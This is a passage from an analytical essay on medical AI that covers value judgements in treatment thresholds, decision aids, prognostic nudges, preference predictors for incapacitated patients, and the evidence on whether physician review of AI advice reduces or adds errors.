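When p is 0.15, the ratio is about 5.7. The tool could tell a urologist that surgery makes sense for a man who thinks avoiding the spread of his cancer matters at least six times as much as avoiding a needless operation, which would give her something specific to discuss with him. A rough answer would often be enough, because "two or three, maybe" is well below 5.7. The hard part is learning what a patient values, especially if he is unsure or cannot speak.

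The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* that McDougall had failed to distinguish advice from decision-making. On this view, a system can report what the evidence favours, and the doctor and patient remain free to choose something else. The distinction is sound, but it helps less in a busy clinic. "Surgery is recommended" already contains a judgement about what matters, and a doctor prone to automation bias may pass it on without examining it. Di Nucci's objection would be much stronger if the system reported only the 15%.

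Another objection is that doctors impose their values too. Chandak and colleagues cite Cutler and colleagues (2019), who found that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predicted regional differences in US health spending better than patients' preferences did. A man with early prostate cancer may get surgery largely because he happened to see a surgeon who favours it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* argues that AI could improve on this, because people have to state their values before they can judge how well a system performs, whereas doctors can leave theirs unspoken. The influence of doctors' values is a good reason not to compare AI with an imaginary neutral doctor. The potential benefit of stating values openly is also a reason to prefer McDougall's design to a fixed one, since a system with hidden values would lose that benefit.

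Patients can at least avoid one doctor's values by seeing another doctor. A hospital could offer similar variety by showing clinicians advice from several models, and Chandak and colleagues found about as much variety among their 12 models as among their physicians. But someone would have to choose the models and decide what to do when their advice differed, and those choices would also involve values. For a decision like Marcus's, it seems simpler to ask him.

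Flexibility is much less attractive in allocation than in treatment. If the liver score adapted to each patient's values, the 30-year-old could ask it to count lifetime survival and the 65-year-old only urgency, and someone would still have to choose between them. A public rule applies the same weights to both and is easier to check. For example, in *Share your view on how livers are offered*, PSC Support cited a study showing that people aged 25 to 55 scored lower than others when all else was equal. It would have been much harder to prove that seven transplant centres had each quietly favoured older patients. The same reasoning applies to the risk scores that child protection agencies use to help decide which families to investigate.

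This advantage depends on people being able to see the rule and argue about it, which patients found difficult with the liver score. A uniform rule also doesn't treat people equally in every sense. A fixed threshold of 0.20 for prostate surgery would apply to every man but suit only those whose values matched it. Nobody else loses much if Marcus has surgery and Tomás does not, so there is little reason to impose the same threshold on both.

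Some decisions involve both treatment and allocation. A 14-year-old boy considering growth hormone may reasonably think two extra centimetres are worth years of injections, and a value-flexible system should take that seriously when advising him. His insurer also has to consider what else the money could pay for. It would be reasonable to base the choice of whether to seek treatment on his values, and the choice of whether other people pay for it on a published rule that is open to appeal.

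## Asking for or predicting what the patient wants

To base treatment on a patient's values, clinicians have to find out what those values are. A decision aid lets patients state their values, a prognostic alert prompts clinicians to ask about them, and a preference predictor estimates them for patients who can no longer answer.

### Decision aids

In shared decision-making, the clinician brings the options and evidence, the patient brings what matters to them, and they choose together. Decision aids prepare patients for that conversation. *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions*, a summary from Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, describes them as pamphlets, videos or web pages that set out the benefits and harms of each option and help people work out which matter most to them. An aid for Marcus and Tomás might show drawings of 100 men, with three shaded to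 represent those who die of the cancer within 15 years. Marcus and Tomás might then each rate how much he would mind leaking urine and how much he would mind living with an untreated tumour. Each man's doctor could start the conversation from his ratings.

The full review, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, people who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge and were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately. They were also 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, so if 40 in 100 people would do so with usual care, 70 would with an aid. The reviewers are only moderately certain of this last result, which comes from 21 trials. Aids did not change how much people regretted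 their decisions. Using one during a consultation made it about a minute and a half longer.

"Usual care" in these trials sometimes meant no information at all, which made it easier for the aids to show a benefit. An aid may add less where patients already receive good support. *Effectiveness of a patient decision aid for women considering post-mastectomy breast reconstruction* found that women with and without the aid felt equally well informed. It also cites two earlier trials in which web-based aids did not reduce decisional conflict (how torn or unsure people feel about a choice) compared with enhanced standard care.

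The Cochrane searches ended in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the results may not apply to conversational aids. Unlike a pamphlet, a chatbot could ask a follow-up question when someone's ratings seem to conflict. Evidence on whether this helps is still early. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a small pilot trial in which people considering a genetic test for hereditary cancer had much less decisional conflict with a chatbot than without one (33 against 53 on a 100-point scale). The two groups' knowledge scores ended up almost the same, at 4.0 and 3.9 out of 10, so the chatbot may have made people more comfortable with the decision without making them better informed.

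Chatbots also seem better at helping patients prepare than at recommending treatment. *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* reports preliminary evidence that a language model helped patients with this childhood joint disease reflect on their preferences before an appointment. Rheumatologists found most of its output acceptably safe, but agreement on its treatment recommendations was low.

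Conversational aids may work worst for the people who most need help. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, an AI decision aid tried to identify the diagnoses, procedures and medications that simulated patients described. Its top-ranked match was correct 81.9% of the time for patients with proficient health literacy, but 47.6% of the time for those with limited literacy. Real patients may differ from simulated ones, but a developer who tests an aid only on articulate volunteers could easily miss this problem. Having patients explain the information back is a partial remedy. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* notes that older digital tools were most useful when patients did this or actively reviewed the information.

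### How asking can change the answer

A questionnaire works best if the patient already knows the answers. Marcus knows that he can't bear waiting. But before a diagnosis, few men have considered how much incontinence they would accept to make a cancer less likely to spread, and they partly work it out while talking about it. A man who has just answered three questions about leakage will probably still have it in mind when asked about surgery next. If the questions cover only survival and side effects, he may never mention worry. The same man could therefore sincerely give different answers to two careful interviewers.

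A tool that tells patients what they are likely to want could influence them even more. *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making* (2026) describes a trial of such a tool in Taiwan with 367 men who were deciding whether to have a PSA test to screen for prostate cancer. All of them watched a video, spoke with staff and rated what mattered to them. About half then saw a message that began "Your most likely choice is" and gave a model's prediction, which was either that the man would accept the test or that he would reconsider or refuse it. The model based its prediction on the man's answers and the choices of earlier patients. Men who saw the message reported decisional conflict 0.44 standard deviations lower than men who did not.

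Of the 185 men who saw a message, 55 (29.7%) chose the test, compared with 44 of the 182 men (24.2%) in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper claims that the message strongly influenced men's choices, because 50.7% of those the model predicted would choose the test did so, compared with 24.2% of the control group. This comparison is misleading because it compares men selected as likely to choose the test with a control group that was not selected in this way. The message could still have encouraged some men to choose the test and discouraged others, with little effect on the total. To find out, researchers could run the model on the control group without showing the results, then compare men with the same prediction across the two groups.

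The model also seems to have predicted less accurately than its developers expected. During development, it wrongly predicted acceptance for about 3% of the men who declined. In the trial, it did so for 33 of the 130 men (about 25%) who saw a message and then declined. Some of them may have reacted against the message, so the trial may understate the model's accuracy. But if the message had mostly persuaded men to follow it, the trial would have overstated that accuracy. An unsure patient may take "your most likely choice" as a fact about himself, so the tool should at least show him how often its predictions are wrong.

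Gerdes (2025), in *Human-Centered AI in Healthcare*, defends a related practice, in which AI ranks the treatments before the patient sees them. Critics object that the ranking steers patients and is not based on their values. Gerdes replies that too much information also undermines a patient's autonomy. Patients with an unranked list may have to ask the doctor to compare one pair of treatments after another until they are exhausted. A ranked list lets them spend their effort on deciding where they disagree with it.

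This is a reasonable argument for a cancer with ten possible drug combinations, but a weaker one for Marcus, who can easily keep surgery, radiation and surveillance in mind. Gerdes also suggests that the ranking can reflect what a rational agent would consider best for themselves, but no single ranking would suit patients with different treatment thresholds. Asking about the patient's values before ranking the options would help.

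AI could also help doctors ask and explain better. Cedars-Sinai's *RCT of NLP Based Feedback for Improving SDM* is the registry entry for a trial with 24 physicians and 259 men newly diagnosed with localised prostate cancer. The trial will test whether AI feedback on how physicians discuss the main trade-offs improves their consultations and the men's decisions.

### Prompting a conversation

Most people with cancer die without any record of a discussion about their goals and treatment preferences, partly because oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) tested a way to get clinicians at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics to hold more serious-illness conversations. These are structured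 discussions of what a patient understands about the illness and wants from treatment.

Every Thursday, a model used medical records to estimate the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician received an email that compared their number of conversations with that of their colleagues and linked to a list of up to six patients with the highest risk. The list excluded patients with a risk below 10%. On the morning of a listed patient's appointment, the clinician received a text message suggesting the conversation, unless the clinician had opted out or the patient had recently had one.

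The trial had a stepped-wedge design. All the clinics began with usual care, and after four weeks they started switching to the intervention in random order, two groups at a time, until every clinic had switched. This let the researchers compare clinics that had switched with clinics still waiting. Clinicians recorded conversations at 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients under usual care and at 15.2% with the intervention.

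Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* that most of this increase lasted. Over 40 weeks, the rates were 3.4% and 13.5%. Among patients who died, 7.5% of the intervention group received chemotherapy or immunotherapy in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% of the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in hospital deaths, intensive care use or hospice use.

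The effect on late treatment is much less certain than the effect on conversations. The raw figures give an odds ratio of about 0.70, but the published ratio, which adjusts for clinic and time period, is 0.25, so much of the apparent effect depends on the adjustment. Only 24 patients in the control group received late treatment. Among the high-risk patients, whom the reminders were about, the reduction could be due to chance. A lower rate of late treatment also does not show that patients got what they wanted, because some people want treatment until the end. The study did not measure patients' distress or quality of life.

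Of the 1,417 patients who died during the study, 622 were outside the model's high-risk group, and about two-thirds of the patients in that group were still alive at the end. These errors are tolerable when the estimates only prompt a conversation, because having it early does little harm. They would be far more serious if a hospital used the same estimates to decide who should stop chemotherapy.

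Later trials have mostly found smaller effects. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, studied 4,450 high-risk patients whose clinicians all received the text reminders. Some clinicians also received comparisons with their peers, and some patients received a short questionnaire to prepare them. Within six months, 11.2% of patients in the reminders-only group had a recorded conversation, compared with 11.5% in each group with one addition and 14.1% in the group with both. Aggressive care at the end of life did not change significantly. Since peer comparisons added almost nothing on their own, the lists and text messages probably caused most of the effect in the original trial.

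The questionnaire also shows why a form cannot replace the conversation. Of the patients who answered, 62% were willing to go through "everything" to potentially live longer, but some of them may not have pictured months on a ventilator. An oncologist could ask whether "everything" included that.

A reminder can also change who has the conversation more than whether it happens. Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, alerted hospital physicians to patients at high risk of death. The alerted physicians recorded conversations with 34.7% of these patients, compared with 19.6% for physicians without alerts. When the researchers counted conversations by any clinician, the figures were 52.8% and 42.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some alerted physicians may have had conversations that a colleague would otherwise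 have had.

A hospital may be able to choose patients for these conversations without a mortality model. The ASCO Post's *Two-Pronged Nudges Result in Timely Conversations Around Priorities of Cancer Care* reports a trial of 1,051 patients chosen because they were starting treatments associated with a poor prognosis. Within 60 days, 17.3% had a recorded conversation when both they and their clinicians received a prompt, compared with 10.7% when neither did. Software that searched all the clinicians' notes found conversations for 32.5% and 22.6% respectively, so trials that count only one kind of record miss many conversations. A hospital could try this simple rule for choosing patients first, although the trial did not compare it with a mortality model.

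*Enhancing goals of care discussions* (Poco, Shah and Malhotra, 2026) reviewed 51 studies of prompts to clinicians, with or without AI. The randomised trials gave a pooled odds ratio of 2.20, so if 10 in 100 patients would have had a recorded discussion without prompts, about 20 would with them. None of these trials had a low risk of bias. Only two of the 51 studies measured the quality of communication, and both found an improvement. Prompts therefore fairly clearly lead to more recorded discussions, but it is much less clear whether those discussions are good.

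Hospitals can also use an algorithm to bring in someone other than the busy oncologist. Healio's *AI-driven algorithm yields ‘practical, scalable framework’ to increase palliative care use* (2024) describes a randomised study in which an algorithm referred patients to palliative care by default. Use of specialist palliative care rose fourfold, and fewer of the patients who died had chemotherapy near the end of life. A default referral seems to change care more than a reminder does, but it relies on a stronger assumption about what the patient would want.

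### Predicting for patients who cannot speak

If Tomás were unconscious and had left no instructions, neither a decision aid nor a reminder to talk to him would help. In many countries, a relative would act as his surrogate and decide by substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances and an ethical claim that the surrogate should make that choice, even if they would prefer another.

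Relatives are often wrong about what a patient would want. The same paper cites a systematic review that found errors in about a third of cases. Researchers can measure this by asking people who can still speak what they would want in an imagined illness, then asking their relatives to guess the answers. The error rate may differ in a real emergency, when the patient's own view might also have changed. Written instructions would help, but *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave none, and that those that exist often do not cover the situation that arises.

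In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a preference predictor, a statistical model that estimates what a patient who cannot speak for themselves would choose. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, values and experiences, and the treatment they would want in various medical situations. The model would then use facts about an unconscious patient, such as age, education and religion, to estimate the probability that the patient would want a particular treatment. Rid and Wendler argue that, for the average person, this could be at least as accurate as a surrogate.

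However, a predictor could be more accurate than relatives on average without knowing much about individual patients. Suppose 80% of people would refuse a ventilator in some condition. A model that always predicted refusal would be right 80% of the time, compared with about two-thirds for relatives, but it would be wrong about every person who wanted the ventilator. Relatives, though less accurate overall, might recognise some of those people. Anyone testing a predictor should therefore report its accuracy separately for patients with unusual preferences.

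The main ethical objection is that a prediction doesn't rest on reasons the patient endorsed. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* summarises the argument that medical decisions should reflect a patient's own values instead of correlations with traits such as race, age or socioeconomic status. Even if most men of Tomás's age and religion would refuse a ventilator, his own reason for refusing might be that he watched a friend decline. On this view, a doctor who acts on the statistic could do what Tomás would have wanted and still fail to respect him as the person who should decide.

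One reply is that relatives guess too, and may rely on their own wishes or on cruder generalisations than a survey's. If Tomás cared mainly about getting the treatment he would have chosen, he might prefer whichever method was right more often. But he might also care about who decides and why, so he might not prefer the more accurate method.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded to the objection by proposing to train a language model further on the individual patient's social media posts and other writings, so that its prediction reflected the patient's own values. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, their 2026 reply to critics, still describes the system as "envisioned", so its accuracy for real patients remains an open question despite the large improvements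 in language models since 2024.

Using a patient's own writing weakens the objection but does not remove it. If Tomás had written that he would never want a ventilator, his family could read that and would not need a prediction. If he had written mostly about football, the model would have to infer his wishes from something he never meant as evidence about them. A system would probably be most useful between these extremes, if he had made a few relevant remarks, years apart, among thousands of messages. It could find those remarks and show them to his family with their dates, so that they could judge whether he was joking and whether he had changed his mind.

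Predictors could also change the family's role. Earp and colleagues point out that surrogates struggle to guess what the patient would want and may agonise over having sole responsibility. A prediction that agreed with a wife's judgement could be a great relief to her, but one that disagreed could make her feel that she hardly knew her husband, or make doctors less willing to listen to her. Some patients would rather have their family decide, even if the family might guess wrong. A hospital could reduce these problems by asking patients in advance whether they want a predictor, and by letting the family decide whether to see its estimate.

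### What each design leaves to a person

A decision aid leaves the choice to the patient, but someone still has to compare his answers with what he says in the consultation. If Marcus rates incontinence as his greatest fear and then asks for surgery, he may have misunderstood the risks, or he may have realised that he fears waiting even more. His urologist should ask him which before booking the operation.

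After a prognostic alert, the oncologist still has to hold the whole conversation. She must decide whether today is a good day for it, raise the possibility of death with someone who may not expect it, and respond to what the patient says. Many patients would want a person to listen during this conversation, even if a chatbot could express sympathy well. The oncologist also has to record the patient's wishes where a doctor on the night shift will find them.

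A preference predictor leaves the ethical part of substituted judgment to the surrogate and the doctors. If it gives a 70% chance that Tomás would refuse a ventilator, they still have to decide whether 70% is enough to justify withholding it. They might reasonably want to be more certain, because they could start the ventilator and withdraw it later, but they could not undo his death.

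## What human review adds and what it costs

Decision aids, alerts and drafted messages all let a person reject what the AI produced. This protects patients only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces, although hospitals and regulators usually treat it as a safeguard. Whether she does depends on how good both she and the AI are.

### When review reduces errors

Let e be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. She also makes some wrong overrides, which means that she replaces correct advice with a worse decision. Let o be the share of the AI's correct outputs to which she does this. The error rate after review is then:

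joint error = e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × o

The first term covers the errors she misses, and the second covers the errors she introduces. Review lowers the error rate only if e × d is greater than (1 − e) × o, which rearranges to:

d ÷ o > (1 − e) ÷ e

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (d = 0.5) and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs (o = 0.05). If the AI is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 of its 100 errors and spoils 45 of its 900 correct outputs, so the error rate falls slightly, to 9.5%. If a better AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, she corrects 10 of its 20 errors but spoils 49 of its 980 correct outputs, so the error rate rises to 5.9%, even though she is as skilled as before. With these values of d and o, review adds more errors than it removes once the AI's error rate is below about 9%.

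Patients still do better with the second system than with the first, because 59 errors are fewer than 95. But without review, the second system makes 80 fewer errors than the first, and review cancels more than half of that gain. Checking 1,000 outputs at two minutes each would also take about 33 hours, and with the first system it would reduce errors by only five.

The formula counts all errors equally, which is often unrealistic. With the second system, the reviewer introduces 49 errors and corrects 10, so review would still be worthwhile if the errors she corrected were, on average, more than about five times as serious as those she introduced. That could easily be true if she catches heart attacks the system missed and her own mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary blood tests.

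The formula also treats d and o as fixed, but both probably change as the AI improves. A reviewer who rarely sees a mistake may check less carefully, which lowers d. She may also become more reluctant to overrule the system, which lowers o. If she approves everything, d and o are both zero and the joint error is e. Approving everything therefore wastes time and gives false reassurance, but it does not add errors. Critics who call human oversight merely symbolic and critics who say it makes decisions worse must then be describing different reviewers, or the same reviewer in different cases.

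Review can still be worthwhile for some cases when a system's average error rate is too low to justify reviewing all of them. Suppose 15 of the second system's 20 errors fall among 100 complex cases and the other 5 among 900 simple ones. If the same reviewer checks only the complex cases, she corrects 7 or 8 errors and introduces about 4, so the total falls from 20 to about 17. Checking every case would raise it to 59. Selective review works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are complex.

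Above all, the formula assumes that every case has a right answer. The assumption is reasonable when deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, but not when deciding whether Marcus should have surgery.

### How people and AI perform together

Most research on human–AI teams concerns tasks with a right answer, or at least an agreed score. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

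This average combines two opposite results: the combination beat both people and the AI, by 0.46 standard deviations, where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In the formula's terms, skilled people would have a higher d and a lower o.

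Those experiments mostly predate ChatGPT-style systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found a similar pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, screening and data extraction for the analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. The results varied a great deal between experiments, so neither average is a good prediction for a particular clinic.

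Comparing a team with the better of its two members is also a demanding test, because a hospital has to choose an arrangement before it knows whether the doctors or the AI will do better on its own patients. If it wrongly assumes that the AI is better and removes the doctors, it loses the benefit found in the bird experiment.

Trials with doctors have mostly fitted the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with GPT-4 and conventional resources, or with conventional resources alone. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Part of that gap may reflect how the physicians asked their questions, since many had rarely or never used GPT-4, while the researchers had refined their instructions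 to it beforehand. The 92% also came from only three runs on six cases.

Two years later, some of the same researchers tried to close this gap by changing how physicians and AI worked together. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to collaborate. The system analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the physician's and criticised both. Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with the system, depending on whether the physician or the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly better than the teams. Changing how physicians and AI work together can therefore close much of the gap, but the trial does not show that the physicians added anything to the AI's score.

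These scores may also underrate doctors, because they can reward long lists of tests, as with o1's plan for the patient with Crohn's disease. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), a study with nine primary care physicians, describes the same tendency in scoring guides that penalise omissions more than unnecessary tests or referrals. Under such a guide, a doctor's sensible decision to delete a low-value test from the AI's plan may count as a wrong override. The physicians in the study adopted the AI's suggestions selectively, and very few of the resulting changes made their plans worse.

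### Measuring corrections and wrong overrides

Few studies report d and o, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate them. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin diseases. They first answered alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA, along with passages it had retrieved from guidelines and a textbook. After rating whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one physician did worse with CORA.

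CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, so d was about 0.34. CORA was right in the other 644, and the physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of those, so o was about 0.10. Together they were wrong 17.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% for CORA alone. At these values of d and o, physicians would improve on an AI system only if it was wrong more than about 24% of the time.

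All 31 corrections came from physicians who had the right answer before they saw CORA's. When a physician and CORA both started out wrong, the physician never reached the right answer. This suggests that reviewers mainly catch errors they would not have made themselves, and that d will be low wherever the same cases are hard for doctors and AI.

These figures probably favour the AI. The questions came from existing exams and were limited to those for which CORA had found enough relevant text. The physicians could not look anything up or ask a colleague. The order also differs from ordinary review, in which a doctor often sees the AI's answer first.

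The balance between what human review adds and what it costs changes when the AI is weak. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that recommends how much fluid to give patients with sepsis and whether to give drugs that raise blood pressure. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors had chosen. But this advantage disappeared in complex cases, where doctors most want help.

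The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases. When physicians saw a single recommendation from the model, they chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have done so 31.8% of the time. Physicians without advice did so 47.1% of the time. The advice may therefore have helped even though it was usually poor, but the difference between physicians with and without it was not statistically significant.

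Physicians accepted the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good, so ignoring bad recommendations does not explain the result above. But when the recommendation was poor, they also often chose a treatment close to it, such as the next dose up or down, and these treatments were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. The formula includes only accepting or replacing an answer, so it leaves out cases where a doctor reaches a better answer by adjusting a bad one.

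### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias lowers d, because the reviewer accepts errors she might otherwise have caught. *AI Consilium* (2026) discusses overreliance on incorrect AI advice and cites an early example, a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). Training clinicians to recognise AI's limits seems an obvious remedy.

Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in AI are still vulnerable to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into one group's suggestions and left the other group's free of errors. The group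 with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed ones scored 73.3%.

Consulting the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so flawed advice lowered the group's average. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the 11.6-point difference may come from good advice raising scores, and it is unclear how much worse physicians did with flawed advice than they would have done alone. The trial also did not compare trained physicians with untrained ones, so the course may have helped somewhat.

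The CORA study shows how citations can mislead doctors, even though developers add them so that doctors can check an answer against its source. When CORA was wrong and the physician had started with the right answer, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. A passage about the right disease and drug can look as if it supports a wrong answer even when it doesn't.

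Citations also helped physicians accept good advice. When CORA was right and the physician was wrong, physicians switched to its answer in 77% of cases when they thought a citation supported it and in 34% when they did not. Removing citations might therefore lose more correct answers than it saved. But the study did not randomly vary citation quality, and physicians may have rated a passage as supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing labels that show whether a passage proves the answer or is only about the same subject.

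### The case for leaving the doctor out

Emanuel, Vinod Khosla, Abe Baker-Butler and Neal Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that keeping humans in or on the loop "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at the main cognitive tasks of medicine, and use the 2024 meta-analysis to argue that once AI is consistently better, adding a person reduces its performance. They expect this reduction to grow as AI improves and doctors lose practice. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows by 2030, and perhaps for many.

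Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another study, a Microsoft system diagnosed difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone.

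One of the cited trials involved real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. This is good evidence for automating insulin adjustment towards a target glucose level, but that task is much narrower than managing a patient like Tomás, whose diseases have conflicting treatment needs.

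Emanuel and his co-authors argue that doctors would make good AI worse because of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the topic have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. Algorithm aversion raises o and automation bias lowers d, so both would make a doctor a worse reviewer. The same doctor could easily have both, rejecting good advice that contradicts her first impression and accepting bad advice that agrees with it.

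Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, quotes Emanuel's example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time, where physician reviewers would be more likely to introduce errors than to find them. His claim follows from the formula if o is anywhere near the 10% in the CORA study. A reviewer who caught half of such a system's errors would do net harm if she wrongly overrode more than about one correct output in 2,000. But no study cited in this debate shows an AI reaching that accuracy across ordinary medical practice. Doctors might also override such a system much less often after working with it for a year.

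Two of the authors have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company whose chief executive is his son Neal. This is a reason to check their choice of studies carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong, and the argument relies mainly on a meta-analysis they did not write.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist who writes about medical AI, replied that the claim "remains unproven" because the studies were not based on real-world medicine. Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that many of the studies measured steps such as gathering information or following guidelines, and doing these better does not always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change the rate of treatment failure.

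These replies don't settle whether doctors are better than AI, since a doctor's diagnostic score is no better a measure of patients' health than a model's. They do show that nobody yet knows how large the difference would be in practice, or whether it would favour AI. Not every physician rejects the thesis. Vinay Prasad calls it "absolutely possible" that doctors with AI will make some decisions worse than AI alone would.

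Emanuel accepts that AI needs testing in real clinics and blames the lack of such tests on unsettled regulation, liability and payment. This is partly right, because a hospital that must have a doctor approve every output cannot find out what would happen without that approval. It could still record the AI's recommendation before the doctor sees it, then compare the recommendation and the doctor's decision with what happened to the patient. This would give a fairly good estimate of d and o for diagnoses that later tests confirm, though it would not show how patients would have fared under treatments they never received.

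The meta-analysis also supports a less drastic option than removing doctors. Vaccaro and colleagues say their results do not make combining people and AI a bad idea, and that researchers should look for better ways to do it. In more than 95% of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In their newer analysis, teams with some division of labour did better, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

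The essay's case is therefore strongest for decisions where an AI has proved more accurate than doctors on the clinic's own patients and where someone can check the answer. Requiring a doctor to approve every output for those decisions needs a better justification than the assumption that two opinions are safer than one.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer can correct the AI only if she can still do the work herself. Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, could gradually lower d even if the hospital's oversight policy stayed the same.

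The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced such a system. They looked only at colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

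According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, endoscopists working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before they had started using AI and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If it reflects a real loss of skill, the same doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more patients per 1,000 examinations without AI.

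Three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose that much ability. They may instead have come to rely on the AI's marks and searched less carefully when there were none, a change of habit that would perhaps be easier to reverse. The study was also not randomised, so the doctors may have used AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas. The review notes that changes in the mix of cases, seasonal variation and existing trends could also explain part of the fall.

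Full autonomy for AI would probably deskill doctors more than working in teams with it, since they would stop doing the task altogether, yet Emanuel and his co-authors use deskilling as an argument against such teams. Emanuel himself says that hospitals will need skilled doctors when a power cut or cyberattack takes their computers offline. A hospital could preserve skills by having doctors do some cases without AI, but if the AI improves care, those patients would get somewhat worse care so that later patients had a competent reviewer. Practice on simulated or past cases would avoid this problem, although nobody has shown that it works as well.

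### Designs that make reviewers think

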